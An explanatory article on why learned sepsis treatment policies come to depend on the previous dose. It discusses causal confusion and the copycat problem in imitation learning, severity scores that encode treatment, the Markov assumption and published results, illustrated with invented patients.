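# When a learned treatment policy follows past treatment instead of the patient's condition

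## What does it mean for a policy to follow past treatment instead of the patient?

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on the available information about a patient. Researchers train such policies on hospital records, and sepsis, an illness in which doctors revise doses many times over a few days, has become a prominent test case. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a sepsis policy that reached the highest survival probability possible in its simulated test environment, 0.8751, and found that its choices depended mainly on the volume of fluid the patient had received over the previous four hours. Whether that is a fault depends on what "following past treatment" means, and the phrase can cover three different claims.

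### Sepsis and its two dosing decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) cites an estimate that it plays a part in roughly one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics or antivirals. They also give intravenous fluids to maintain fluid balance, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, to maintain blood pressure. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, describes both as standard parts of treatment. How much of each to give, and when, remains uncertain.

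Most of the machine-learning work on this question uses a coding from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). They divided each patient's stay into four-hour windows and recorded the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window. Both measures have five levels. Level 0 means none, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. The boundaries between levels 1 to 4 are 50, 180 and 530 millilitres per window for fluid, and 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute for vasopressors, with other drugs converted to their norepinephrine equivalent. Combining the fluid and vasopressor levels gives 25 possible treatments per window.

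### One patient's first twelve hours

An invented patient shows how the coding works. The readings are from the start of each window, and the clinician gives the doses during it.

| Window | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Fluid (mL) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Coded treatment (fluid, vasopressor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–4 | 58 | 4.1 | 700 | none | (4, 0) |
| Hours 4–8 | 63 | 3.4 | 400 | 0.05 | (3, 1) |
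| Hours 8–12 | 72 | 2.3 | 100 | 0.05 | (2, 1) |

Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen, so this patient is improving.

The usual mathematical model for such a sequence is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. Here the state is the patient's condition at hours 0, 4 and 8, and the actions are the coded pairs in the last column. The only reward in the simulator of Choudhary and colleagues is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of survival.

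An observation is the part of the patient's state that a decision-maker sees, including blood pressure, lactate, and a few dozen other values. It never captures the whole state. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their data only partially represent the true physiological state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The 700 millilitres from the first window can affect this patient's prospects at hour 8 only through the state at that hour. A memoryless policy is restricted in the same way, since it assigns an action to each observation and keeps no record of earlier ones. It can still follow past treatment, because its designers can include the last dose among its inputs. Gross examined a policy of this type.

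Two common ways to learn a policy from data are behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a program to predict an expert's actions. The patient above supplies three training examples: the readings at hour 0 paired with (4, 0), those at hour 4 with (3, 1), and those at hour 8 with (2, 1). This method ignores whether the patient lived. Reinforcement learning instead searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. But a reward based on survival or death scores the whole course of treatment, so it does not identify which dose would have been right at hour 4.

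### The records and the AI Clinician

Most of this work uses patient data from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Komorowski and colleagues selected 17,083 of these admissions that met the current criteria for sepsis, took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis in each, and used the data to build the AI Clinician.

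They described every four-hour window by 48 variables and used a clustering algorithm to group similar windows into 750 states. They added two end states, for death and discharge. They then counted how often each treatment in each state had led to each next state, and turned the counts into the probabilities T. They threw out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which confined the policy to doses that clinicians had used fairly often. The reward was 100 for survival and -100 for death.

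With those pieces in place, the best policy is a matter of calculation. The value V(s) of a state under a policy π is the reward that a patient in that state can expect from then on:

V(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · [R(s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over all next states s′,

where R is the reward for arriving in s′ and γ, set at 0.99, discounts later rewards very slightly. Policy iteration starts from a random policy, computes these values, switches each state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeats until nothing changes. The team did this for 500 different clusterings, picked the policy that scored best on patients they had held back, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given: patients in the second database received vasopressors 17 percent of the time and would have received them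 30 percent of the time under the AI Clinician.

This design included treatment history from the start, as its 48 variables covered the fluids and vasopressors a patient had received and the fluid balance. To check what drove the recommendations, Komorowski and colleagues fitted a second model that ranked the variables by their importance for predicting each drug. They concluded that the decisions rested mainly on sensible clinical and biological parameters. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor would also count the last dose as a sensible parameter. Choudhary and colleagues later turned the design into ICU-Sepsis, a public simulated environment with 716 states, where Gross trained and examined the policy.

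### Sensitivity, copying and spuriousness

The policy selects a treatment a = π(x, a′), where x is the patient's current measurements and a′ is the previous treatment.

The claim of *sensitivity* is that a changes when a′ changes and x stays fixed. Formally, π(x, a′₁) ≠ π(x, a′₂) for some measurements x and some past treatments a′₁ and a′₂. A single such case makes the claim true, so in practice the frequency and size of the changes are of more interest.

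*Copying* means that the change follows a′, so that the output stays at a′, or within a small step of it, over a wide range of measurements. The extreme case is the persistence rule, π(x, a′) = a′, which repeats the previous treatment whatever the measurements are. A policy that often selects the dose the patient is already getting is not necessarily copying, because patients who change slowly need similar doses from one window to the next. The invented patient's vasopressor level is 1 in both the second and the third window, and a policy with no access to past doses might well produce the same run.

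A policy's dependence on a′ is *spurious* if the link between a′ and the right action holds in the training data but would break in another hospital, another period or another group of patients. In symbols, the policy relies on a probability P(right action | x, a′) that differs between training and use. Judging whether the dependence is spurious requires knowing why the link existed in the training data, which can't be learned from π alone.

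Two more invented patients illustrate the difference between the claims. Both have a mean blood pressure of 66, a lactate of 3.0 and the same values on every other measurement. Patient A received nothing in the last window, coded (0, 0). Patient B received more than 530 millilitres of fluid and a moderate dose of norepinephrine, coded (4, 2).

Suppose a policy selects a lot of fluid (level 3) for A, who has had none, and little (level 1) for B, who has had a lot. The policy is sensitive to past treatment, since nothing else distinguishes the two patients, but it does the opposite of copying that treatment. A doctor could easily defend these choices, because low pressure in someone who has had no fluid is a reason to try some, while the same pressure after a large volume suggests that more may not help.

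A vasopressor policy that repeats the last level gives A none and keeps B at level 2. This policy only copies past treatment, but it may be right. B's pressure is 66 while on the drug, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that vasopressor doses should change gradually because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or disturbances of the heart rhythm. This reason for staying near the last dose comes from how the drug acts on the body, so it would apply in any hospital.

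Under the same persistence rule for fluid, A gets nothing and B gets another large volume. Suppose the policy learned this rule by behavioural cloning in a hospital where doctors order fluids in twelve-hour blocks. The last dose predicts the next one very well there, so the rule scores well. In a hospital where doctors give one large volume and then reassess, a high last dose predicts a low next one. The fluid rule is mathematically identical to the vasopressor rule, but it is spurious because the link it relies on came from an ordering habit.

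A policy's dependence on past treatment can also be spurious without any copying. For example, doctors might reserve large fluid volumes for patients who look sicker at the bedside than their measurements indicate. A high fluid dose in their records would then be a sign of unmeasured severity, and a policy might learn to start vasopressors whenever the fluid dose is high. That policy would fail in a hospital where every patient gets a large volume on arrival.

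Evidence that a policy responds to a′ does not establish that it repeats a′, and even a policy shown to repeat a′ may not fail anywhere. Worrying about failure is reasonable for policies trained on MIMIC-III, whose records reflect one hospital's practice up to 2012. Choudhary and colleagues warn that policies from their simulator may do worse if treatment standards change, but they have not tested this, and the same warning applies to every input whose meaning depends on local practice.

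### Treatment hidden inside severity scores

A policy's inputs often don't separate measurements from past treatment, though the notation π(x, a′) suggests they do. Some policies take past doses as explicit inputs. In *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give their policy the whole sequence of earlier doses because, they argue, a single reading of vital signs gives incomplete information. Other policies leave out the doses but still receive information about treatment through inputs that look like descriptions of the patient's condition.

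The clearest case is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst failure) and adds the ratings. The heart and circulation rating counts drugs as well as blood pressure. *Innate Immune Response After Cardiac Arrest (INNATUS)*, a study protocol based on the original scale, gives 1 point for a mean pressure below 70, 3 points for norepinephrine at any dose up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and 4 points for doses above 0.1. (The protocol extends the original scale with a fifth and a sixth point for doses above 0.2.) *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, a review, confirms that an infusion well below 0.1 scores 3 points if it runs for at least an hour. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* describes the recent revision, SOFA-2, which still counts vasopressors (drugs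 that raise blood pressure) and counts mechanical ventilation in the lung rating.

In the first invented patient, the mean pressure at hour 4 is 63 with no vasopressor, which scores 1 point. At hour 8 it is 72 on a small dose of norepinephrine, which scores 3. The score gets worse only because a doctor started the drug, even though the pressure has improved.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) lists the inputs of a policy, and past fluid and vasopressor doses are not among them. The inputs do include the total SOFA score, mean blood pressure, and the main measurements behind the score's five organ ratings other than circulation: oxygenation and ventilation, platelets, bilirubin, the coma scale, creatinine and fluid output. A network could in principle work out those five ratings and subtract them from the total to get the circulation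 rating. A circulation rating of three points with a normal blood pressure would mean that the patient is on a vasopressor.

That policy's reward also uses the score, subtracting 0.125 for every point SOFA rises. For the invented patient, starting norepinephrine lowers the reward by 0.25 between hour 4 and hour 8 if the other organ ratings stay the same, so a doctor's decision to treat is penalized as if the patient had worsened. The penalty is small compared with the 15 points that depend on survival, and the fall in lactate over the same window adds about 1.6 to the reward.

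Averaging can also mix the effects of treatment into the patient's recorded state. Komorowski and colleagues averaged repeated readings within each four-hour window and totalled the fluid given over windows of the same length. If a doctor started a drug in the first hour, a blood pressure reading from the third hour could reflect that drug and still count as part of the state in which the doctor chose it.

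This complicates the test for sensitivity. Setting the last vasopressor dose to zero while holding x fixed removes only the explicit record of the dose, because the SOFA score in x still reflects it. The policy's output may therefore barely change even if the policy depends a good deal on past treatment.

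## Why does a learner settle on the last treatment?

Clinicians often repeat the treatment a patient is already getting, so the last treatment is a good predictor of the next one. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) measures how good a predictor it is, using models trained to predict the clinician's next decision in four settings: ordering a brain scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease (1,605 patients), choosing a class of drug for rheumatoid arthritis (4,391), dosing fluid and vasopressor in sepsis (20,932), and dosing fluid and sedatives in intensive care for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (7,977). The sepsis task uses MIMIC-III and the usual choice of 25 treatments in each four-hour window.

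The study compared eight ways of representing a patient's history. The simplest gave a model only the current observations or only the previous treatment. Others combined the two, added running summaries of everything earlier, or added one or two past windows in full. The most complete gave a sequence model the entire record.

Their main score was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one case in which the clinician gave a certain treatment and one in which the clinician did not. The AUROC is the chance that the model assigns that treatment a higher probability in the case where the clinician gave it. Guessing scores 50 percent and perfect ranking scores 100. With more than two treatments, the score averages many such comparisons. A small neural network scored as follows on patients held back for testing:

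| Decision to predict | Current observations only | Previous treatment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scan, suspected Alzheimer's | 55.6 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| Drug class, rheumatoid arthritis | 61.1 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Fluid and vasopressor, sepsis | 84.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Fluid and sedatives, COPD | 78.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

The sepsis inputs ranked in the same order with simpler models. Logistic regression scored 82.1 from the observations, 88.0 from the previous treatment and 91.3 from both, and a decision tree scored 78.2, 90.6 and 92.1. Adding the 18 current observations to the previous dose raised the neural network's score by only 3.6 points. One of those observations is the SOFA score, which counts vasopressors, so even the network's 84.1 from observations alone may partly reflect past treatment.

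The contrast is starker in rheumatoid arthritis, where visits are months apart and patients tend to stay on a drug that works. 33 facts about the patient predict the next prescription only a little better than guessing, while the last prescription almost determines it. The Alzheimer's task is the exception because a previous scan does little to predict whether the doctor will order another, so a model gains nothing by relying on it.

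Matsson and colleagues doubted that clinicians' decisions depend on so little, so they grouped the sepsis patients by how fast their NEWS2 changed (the National Early Warning Score 2, a bedside score that rises as vital signs worsen). In each group, they compared logistic regression with a sequence model that had the full history. When logistic regression had only the previous dose as input, it fell short of the sequence model by 10.5 percent in the fastest-improving patients and 9.2 percent in the fastest-worsening, but by only about 7 percent in patients who were barely changing. When it had only the current observations, the shortfall was instead smaller in the fast-changing groups (about 12 percent) than in the stable ones (about 14 percent).

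The previous dose was a poor predictor in the early windows of treatment and a good one later. Matsson and colleagues suggest that patients may stabilize and that clinicians then repeat the same treatment. The previous dose probably predicted poorly early on partly because they coded a missing dose as zero, which gave every patient the same value in the first window.

A model meant to describe what clinicians do should use the previous dose, because that dose predicts the next one. Problems start when the same model is used to choose doses.

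### A dose that repeats nine times in ten

Suppose a drug has two doses, low and high, and the clinician always gives the right one. The right dose is the same as the last dose in 90 percent of windows. One vital sign indicates the right dose 80 percent of the time, and for a given right dose, its errors don't depend on the last dose.

A predictor that combines these two clues correctly adds up their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour. The last dose counts for ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20, and the vital sign for ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. If the last dose was high, then

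- when the vital sign also points to high, the log-odds of high are 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58 (after rounding), a probability of 97 percent;
- when the vital sign points to low, they are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, a probability of 69 percent.

After a high dose, another high dose is more likely than a low one, whatever the vital sign shows. The most accurate predictor therefore follows the persistence rule and always picks the last dose, even though it could use the vital sign. It is right in 90 percent of all windows but at none of the change points, the windows in which the clinician switched dose. A predictor that uses only the vital sign is right 80 percent of the time, both overall and at change points.

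The AUROC for this example is 80 percent from the vital sign, 90 from the last dose and 95.4 from both, close to what the neural network achieved on sepsis. Adding the vital sign improves the ranking because it moves the probability between 69 and 97 percent, but it never changes which dose is chosen. We therefore can't tell from the sepsis scores how often a policy built on such a model would depart from the last dose.

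More records would not help, because the persistence rule is already the best use of these two inputs, but better measurements would. If a second vital sign is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the two together count for 2.77 and outweigh the last dose when they agree. Overall accuracy rises only from 90 to 92.8 percent, but accuracy at change points rises from 0 to 64 percent. A training method that counts correct predictions gives very little credit for that improvement.

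Shorter time steps make the problem worse. With hourly records of the same patients, the dose would repeat in about 97 percent of steps. The last dose would then have a weight of about 3.6, and three vital signs would have to agree to outweigh it.

### When the policy's own doses become its input

When the one-sign policy treats a patient, its record of the last dose comes from its own previous choice instead of a clinician's. It therefore repeats its first dose in every later window, whatever the vital sign shows. If it starts with low, for example, it keeps giving low.

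In the records, the last dose was informative about the patient's condition because a clinician had examined the patient before choosing it. When the policy chooses the doses, the last dose no longer provides that information, because it was based on the dose before it.

Suppose the first dose was right and the right dose switches in 10 percent of windows, whatever the policy does. (This is generous, because a wrong dose would also affect the patient.) After n windows, a policy that repeats the last dose is right with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8ⁿ, which is 90 percent after one window, 76 percent after three, 63 percent after a day and 51 percent after three days. A policy that uses only the vital sign stays at 80 percent and is ahead from the third window on, though in any test on the clinicians' records it would score 80 percent and the repeating policy 90.

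With two vital signs, however, a policy that keeps its last dose unless both signs point the other way settles at about 90 percent accuracy while acting on its own doses. A policy that uses the two signs without the last dose reaches only 80 percent, because the signs often disagree and its choice is then a guess. The last dose helps here because it is a rough record of earlier signs. Feedback from a policy's own actions therefore does severe damage only when the measurements are too weak to override it. A real sepsis policy has dozens of inputs, so it is more likely to fail by changing the dose late than by never changing it.

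### Causal confusion

The record of the last dose stops being informative once the policy sets the dose itself. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a lawn sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because people run sprinklers at certain times of year, but someone who switches the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so. In causal inference, p(s | d) is the probability of s among cases where d happened to occur, and p(s | do(d)) is its probability when someone sets d from outside. In a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, setting d removes the arrows that lead into it.

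de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, applied this to behavioural cloning. In their graph, the previous state and the previous action influence everything the learner observes now. Only some of those observations influence the expert's present action. The rest are nuisance variables: they correlate with the expert's action because they share its history, but they don't cause it.

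Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well because the light is on for nearly all of every braking manoeuvre. On the road, such a policy never starts braking, because the light stays off until it brakes. An identical network with the dashboard masked out has to learn to brake from seeing the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

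To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues used five standard control tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The expert in each task was a program trained by reinforcement learning. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same expert demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol.

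The networks given the previous action and those not given it both predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. When they performed the tasks, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks with it needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

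They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions as input:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

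The policy with history predicted better than the one without it but drove little more than half as far. The spreads for interventions and collisions overlap, so distance is the most convincing driving measure.

Extra information can do harm because nothing in the training data leads the network to ignore it. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each MountainCar input reveals about the expert's action. The previous action, a nuisance variable, shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two true causes shared 0.707 and 0.377 bits. By this measure, the previous action is more informative than one of the true causes. The harm appears only when the policy acts, because its own errors then enter the record of past actions and the correlation it relied on disappears.

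The same measurements show why recorded data alone can't establish which inputs are causes. Standard causal discovery methods test whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, all three inputs, including the true causes, then carried less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine the present state. These methods would therefore find no causes of the expert's action.

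De Haan and colleagues therefore proposed to intervene. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained one network to act under any of them by randomly masking inputs and giving it the mask as an extra input. They then searched for the right mask, either by running the network in the environment under different masks and favouring those that earned more reward, or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the masked policies disagreed most. On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for some tens of episodes identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance. Expert queries helped on those two tasks but not on the Atari games.

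Running policies under different masks would be unsafe in a hospital, because it means treating patients with policies that are mostly wrong. Asking doctors about recorded cases would be safe, but that method worked less well in these experiments.

Their experiments differ from medicine because the previous action they added had never been an input to their experts, so any reliance on it was a mistake. Doctors do look at the last dose before choosing the next one. Past treatment is therefore a real cause of present treatment, and a policy that uses the last dose has not necessarily mistaken a correlate for a cause. It can still give the last dose too much weight, because the dose also carries information about everything the doctor noticed but nobody recorded.

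### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of causal confusion, in which the misleading input is the expert's previous action. They called this the copycat problem. In their example, a driver brakes for many frames at a red light, then accelerates for many frames after it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one frame of the recording, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

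They expected the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily work out the previous action from its input. Sepsis records meet both conditions. In robotics, a policy that sees only the current camera frame usually can't tell what the last action was, which protects it from the problem. Limiting a sepsis policy's input to one window doesn't protect it in the same way if that window contains the last dose, or a SOFA score that reveals it.

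To check for copying, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each clone two successive observations. They trained a separate small network to predict a robot's next action from its last nine actions alone. Copying should make a clone's actions easier to predict than the expert's, and they were easier to predict on all six robots. The prediction error was about three times smaller for the clone than for the expert on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), eight times smaller on Hopper and almost forty times smaller on Humanoid. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

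Predictability is indirect evidence, because a smooth but competent policy would also be easy to predict. The link between predictability and reward across six robots is a correlation. It is harder to find another explanation for the robots that never moved.

This kind of copying is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails where the cue no longer indicates the right answer. The cue can be something other than a past action, as *LangForce* (2026) shows with robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The researchers trained one model on camera images and instructions, and another on images alone. On three of four test sets, the image-only model succeeded nearly as often as the full model, for example 90.2 percent of the time against 97.8, because each scene in those sets went with a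 single task. On the fourth set, where the same scene could call for several tasks, the image-only model succeeded 9.8 percent of the time against 97.4 for the full model.

A change point, where the right dose differs from the last one, tests a treatment policy in the same way that the fourth test set tested these robots. Everywhere else the two doses are the same, so a policy that just repeats the last dose makes no errors.

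### Newer robot and driving policies

The experiments of 2019 and 2020 used small networks and simulated tasks, and were usually taken to show that imitators do better without history. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports part of that conclusion.

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) argue in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that the problem persists in driving and that the usual tests partly hide it. They worry that a planner may just extrapolate the car's recent motion, and that most evaluations would reward this because the future follows closely from the past in recorded data. They built a benchmark that gives a planner the same second of past motion with several different destinations, such as a left turn or a lane change, so that extrapolation can't be right for all of them.

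The same thing may happen in robots that combine cameras with sensors for their own joint positions. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the joint signals can be the easier cue when a robot switches from one motion to another, so policies underuse their cameras at those moments.

Some learned policies use the past too little. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on regression policies, which output a single best guess at the expert's action, and diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a plausible sequence of actions. On three simulated tasks, the regression policies were more predictable from their previous action than the human demonstrators were,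 as in the older work. The diffusion policies were less predictable than the demonstrators by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Torne and colleagues improved the diffusion policies by training them to reproduce their past actions as well as future ones.

The claim that history makes policies perform worse is in doubt. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 diffusion policies with histories of up to 80 time steps. Long histories did no harm on an easy lifting task, regardless of the amount of data. On harder tasks, they reduced success when demonstrations were scarce, but this effect shrank with more data. One common network design failed badly with long histories, while another still worked. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause, and note that nobody has rigorously established how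 far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

Copying therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. The sepsis policies described so far don't use diffusion, so the newer robot results give little reason to think those policies avoid copying. More records may not fix the problem, even though more demonstrations did for these robots. More data reduces overfitting, but in the two-dose example the persistence rule is the best predictor however many patients there are. Whether more records would help a hospital depends on how much of the clinician's reasoning its measurements capture.

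### Learning from reward instead of from clinicians

The argument so far applies to imitation, which trains a policy to agree with an expert. Reinforcement learning can correct copying because it scores the consequences of treatment. Suppose the two-dose policy with one vital sign earns one point for every right dose over three days, or 18 windows. The persistence rule, which keeps repeating the first dose, earns about 11 points on average, while following the vital sign earns 14.4. A learner that tries both in this environment will drop the persistence rule, even though imitation would have favored it.

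De Haan and colleagues saw something similar with generative adversarial imitation learning, which also copies an expert but lets the learner act in the environment and compares its behaviour with the expert's. Adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to this method on Hopper, but the method needed about 1,500 practice episodes and never got above chance on the Atari games. In driving, Zhou and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning and report that the resulting planners were safer and more adaptable than those trained by imitation alone.

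The correction works only if copying the last treatment lowers the learner's reward. A learner can't practise on 1,500 sepsis patients, so researchers train treatment policies on hospital records or on simulators built from them. Either source can lack this penalty. If clinicians almost always repeated the dose in some state, the records contain hardly any patients who got something else, so the learner has little evidence that another choice would have been better. The AI Clinician's cut-off for rare transitions makes this worse, because it also removes rare departures from routine.

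Gross trained his sepsis policy by reinforcement learning, so its reliance on the last fluid dose can't come directly from imitating clinicians. The policy performed optimally in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, so this reliance did not lower its score. The last dose may be a sound guide in the simulator, or the simulator may lack the patients for whom it would be a bad guide.

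## When should a policy use treatment history?

A policy should include the last dose as an input if that dose changes the effect of the next one or helps to show the patient's condition. Whether it does either depends on the information already in the other inputs.

### The Markov assumption

In a Markov decision process, the past can affect the future only through the present state. A designer who builds that state from current measurements alone, such as blood pressure and lactate, therefore assumes that past treatment matters only to the extent that its effects show up in those measurements.

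If the assumption holds, a policy gains nothing from history. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, prove that some policy based on the present state alone then does at least as well as every policy that also uses the past. If the assumption fails, the best policy may need earlier states and actions. The simplest kind of failure is a process of order k, in which the next state depends on the last k states and actions:

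P(sₜ₊₁ | entire history) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, …, sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁).

An ordinary Markov decision process has k = 1. For a larger k, the designer can restore the Markov assumption by defining the state as the last k sets of measurements plus the treatments given between them. The state omits relevant history if k is too small, and the learned policy becomes noisy if k is too large.

Shi and colleagues developed a statistical test for choosing k. They increase k until the test no longer finds that older measurements and actions help to predict the next state. They applied it to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, with one insulin decision per hour. The measurements were average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise. At a significance threshold of 0.01, the test rejected k = 1, 2 and 3 but not k = 4 (p = 0.068).

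They then trained a policy for each order on three of the patients and estimated its value on the other three, for all 20 ways of splitting the group. Values closer to zero are better. The policy that used only the latest hour scored −90.82, and the order-two policy scored −57.53, so most of the gain came from adding a single earlier hour. The order-four policy scored best of the ten, at −52.57, and orders five to ten did slightly worse. These estimates come from the records of six people. The added hours also contained past glucose readings as well as past insulin, so the gain isn't due to the doses alone.

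A similar analysis would be harder for sepsis. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024), which also addresses the choice of k, assumes that the distribution of states stays the same over time. This assumption is more plausible for eight weeks of diabetes than for three days of intensive care, when many patients clearly improve or worsen.

### When the patient's condition is hidden

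Adding a few past windows does not always restore the Markov assumption. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the true state is hidden and the decision-maker sees only observations that depend on it. Shi and colleagues show that these observations generally violate the assumption no matter how many past measurements are added, because older observations still carry some information about the hidden state.

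The test case was a standard puzzle in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening correctly indicates the tiger's door 70 percent of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected score of 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 100 = −23. After three sounds that agree, the chance of being right is 93 percent and the expected score is about +2. A policy that uses only the latest sound should therefore never open a door, but one that also uses earlier sounds sometimes should.

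Medical models of this type keep a belief, which is a probability for each condition the patient might have. *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Simulating Clinical Decision-Making* (2013) recommends them for clinical data because measurements are often noisy or missing. After treatment a and a new observation o, the belief b changes to

b′(h′) ∝ P(o | h′, a) · Σ P(h′ | h, a) · b(h), summed over all previous conditions h,

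where h′ is the patient's condition now. The past treatment a appears twice, since it may have changed the condition and it also affects what the new reading means.

Suppose a patient's circulation is equally likely to be recovering or failing, and the next blood pressure reading is normal. Without a vasopressor, 80 percent of recovering patients and 20 percent of failing patients would have a normal reading, so the probability that this patient is recovering rises to 80 percent. On a vasopressor, the figures might be 90 and 70 percent, because the drug holds the pressure up in either case. The same reading then raises the probability of recovery only to 56 percent. A policy that doesn't have the dose as an input has to respond to the reading the same way with or without the drug, so here using treatment history makes the policy follow the patient's condition more closely.

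### Sepsis policies trained without past doses

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues measured how a sepsis policy changes when its inputs exclude past doses. They used data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients from 2008 to 2012, with up to 72 hours of each stay divided into one-hour windows. If a measurement came after a treatment in the same window, they moved it to the next window so that the state used to explain a treatment did not include that treatment's effects.

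Their learner was a dueling double deep Q-network. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward after giving treatment a in state s, and recommends the treatment with the highest estimate. "Double" means that a second copy of the network helps compute the training targets, and "dueling" means that the network estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each treatment. The reward at each step was the fall in the log-odds of death within 30 days, as estimated by a separate prediction model. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network compressed each patient's record so far into a state summary. One version of the summary included the total fluid and vasopressor given up to the previous window, and the other did not.

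Without the totals, average recommended doses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluid. The policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point for every patient. When Lu and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar network, the policy without past doses recommended the maximum of both treatments most of the time.

Leaving out treatment history may make excess treatment look beneficial. Heavy past treatment can make further treatment less useful and the patient's outlook worse, and it also makes clinicians less likely to treat again. This misleads a learner in an invented example of 200 patients with identical current measurements, half of whom have already had a lot of treatment.

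| Past treatment | Patients treated again | Survival if treated again | Survival if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 of 100 | 90% | 80% |
| A lot | 20 of 100 | 50% | 60% |

Further treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 10 in the second. A learner without data on past treatment pools the groups, and in the pooled data 82 percent of treated patients survived, against 64 percent of untreated ones. It therefore estimates that treatment raises survival by 18 points and recommends it for everyone. Patients who follow that recommendation soon join the second group, where further treatment harms them.

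This explanation fits the results, but Lu and colleagues did not test it separately. Their evidence is also limited to how often each policy would choose each of the 25 treatments for recorded patients. They avoided judging policies by estimated patient outcomes because such estimates can be biased and vary widely. They call treatment at every time step obviously harmful, which is a reasonable clinical judgement, but no patient was treated this way.

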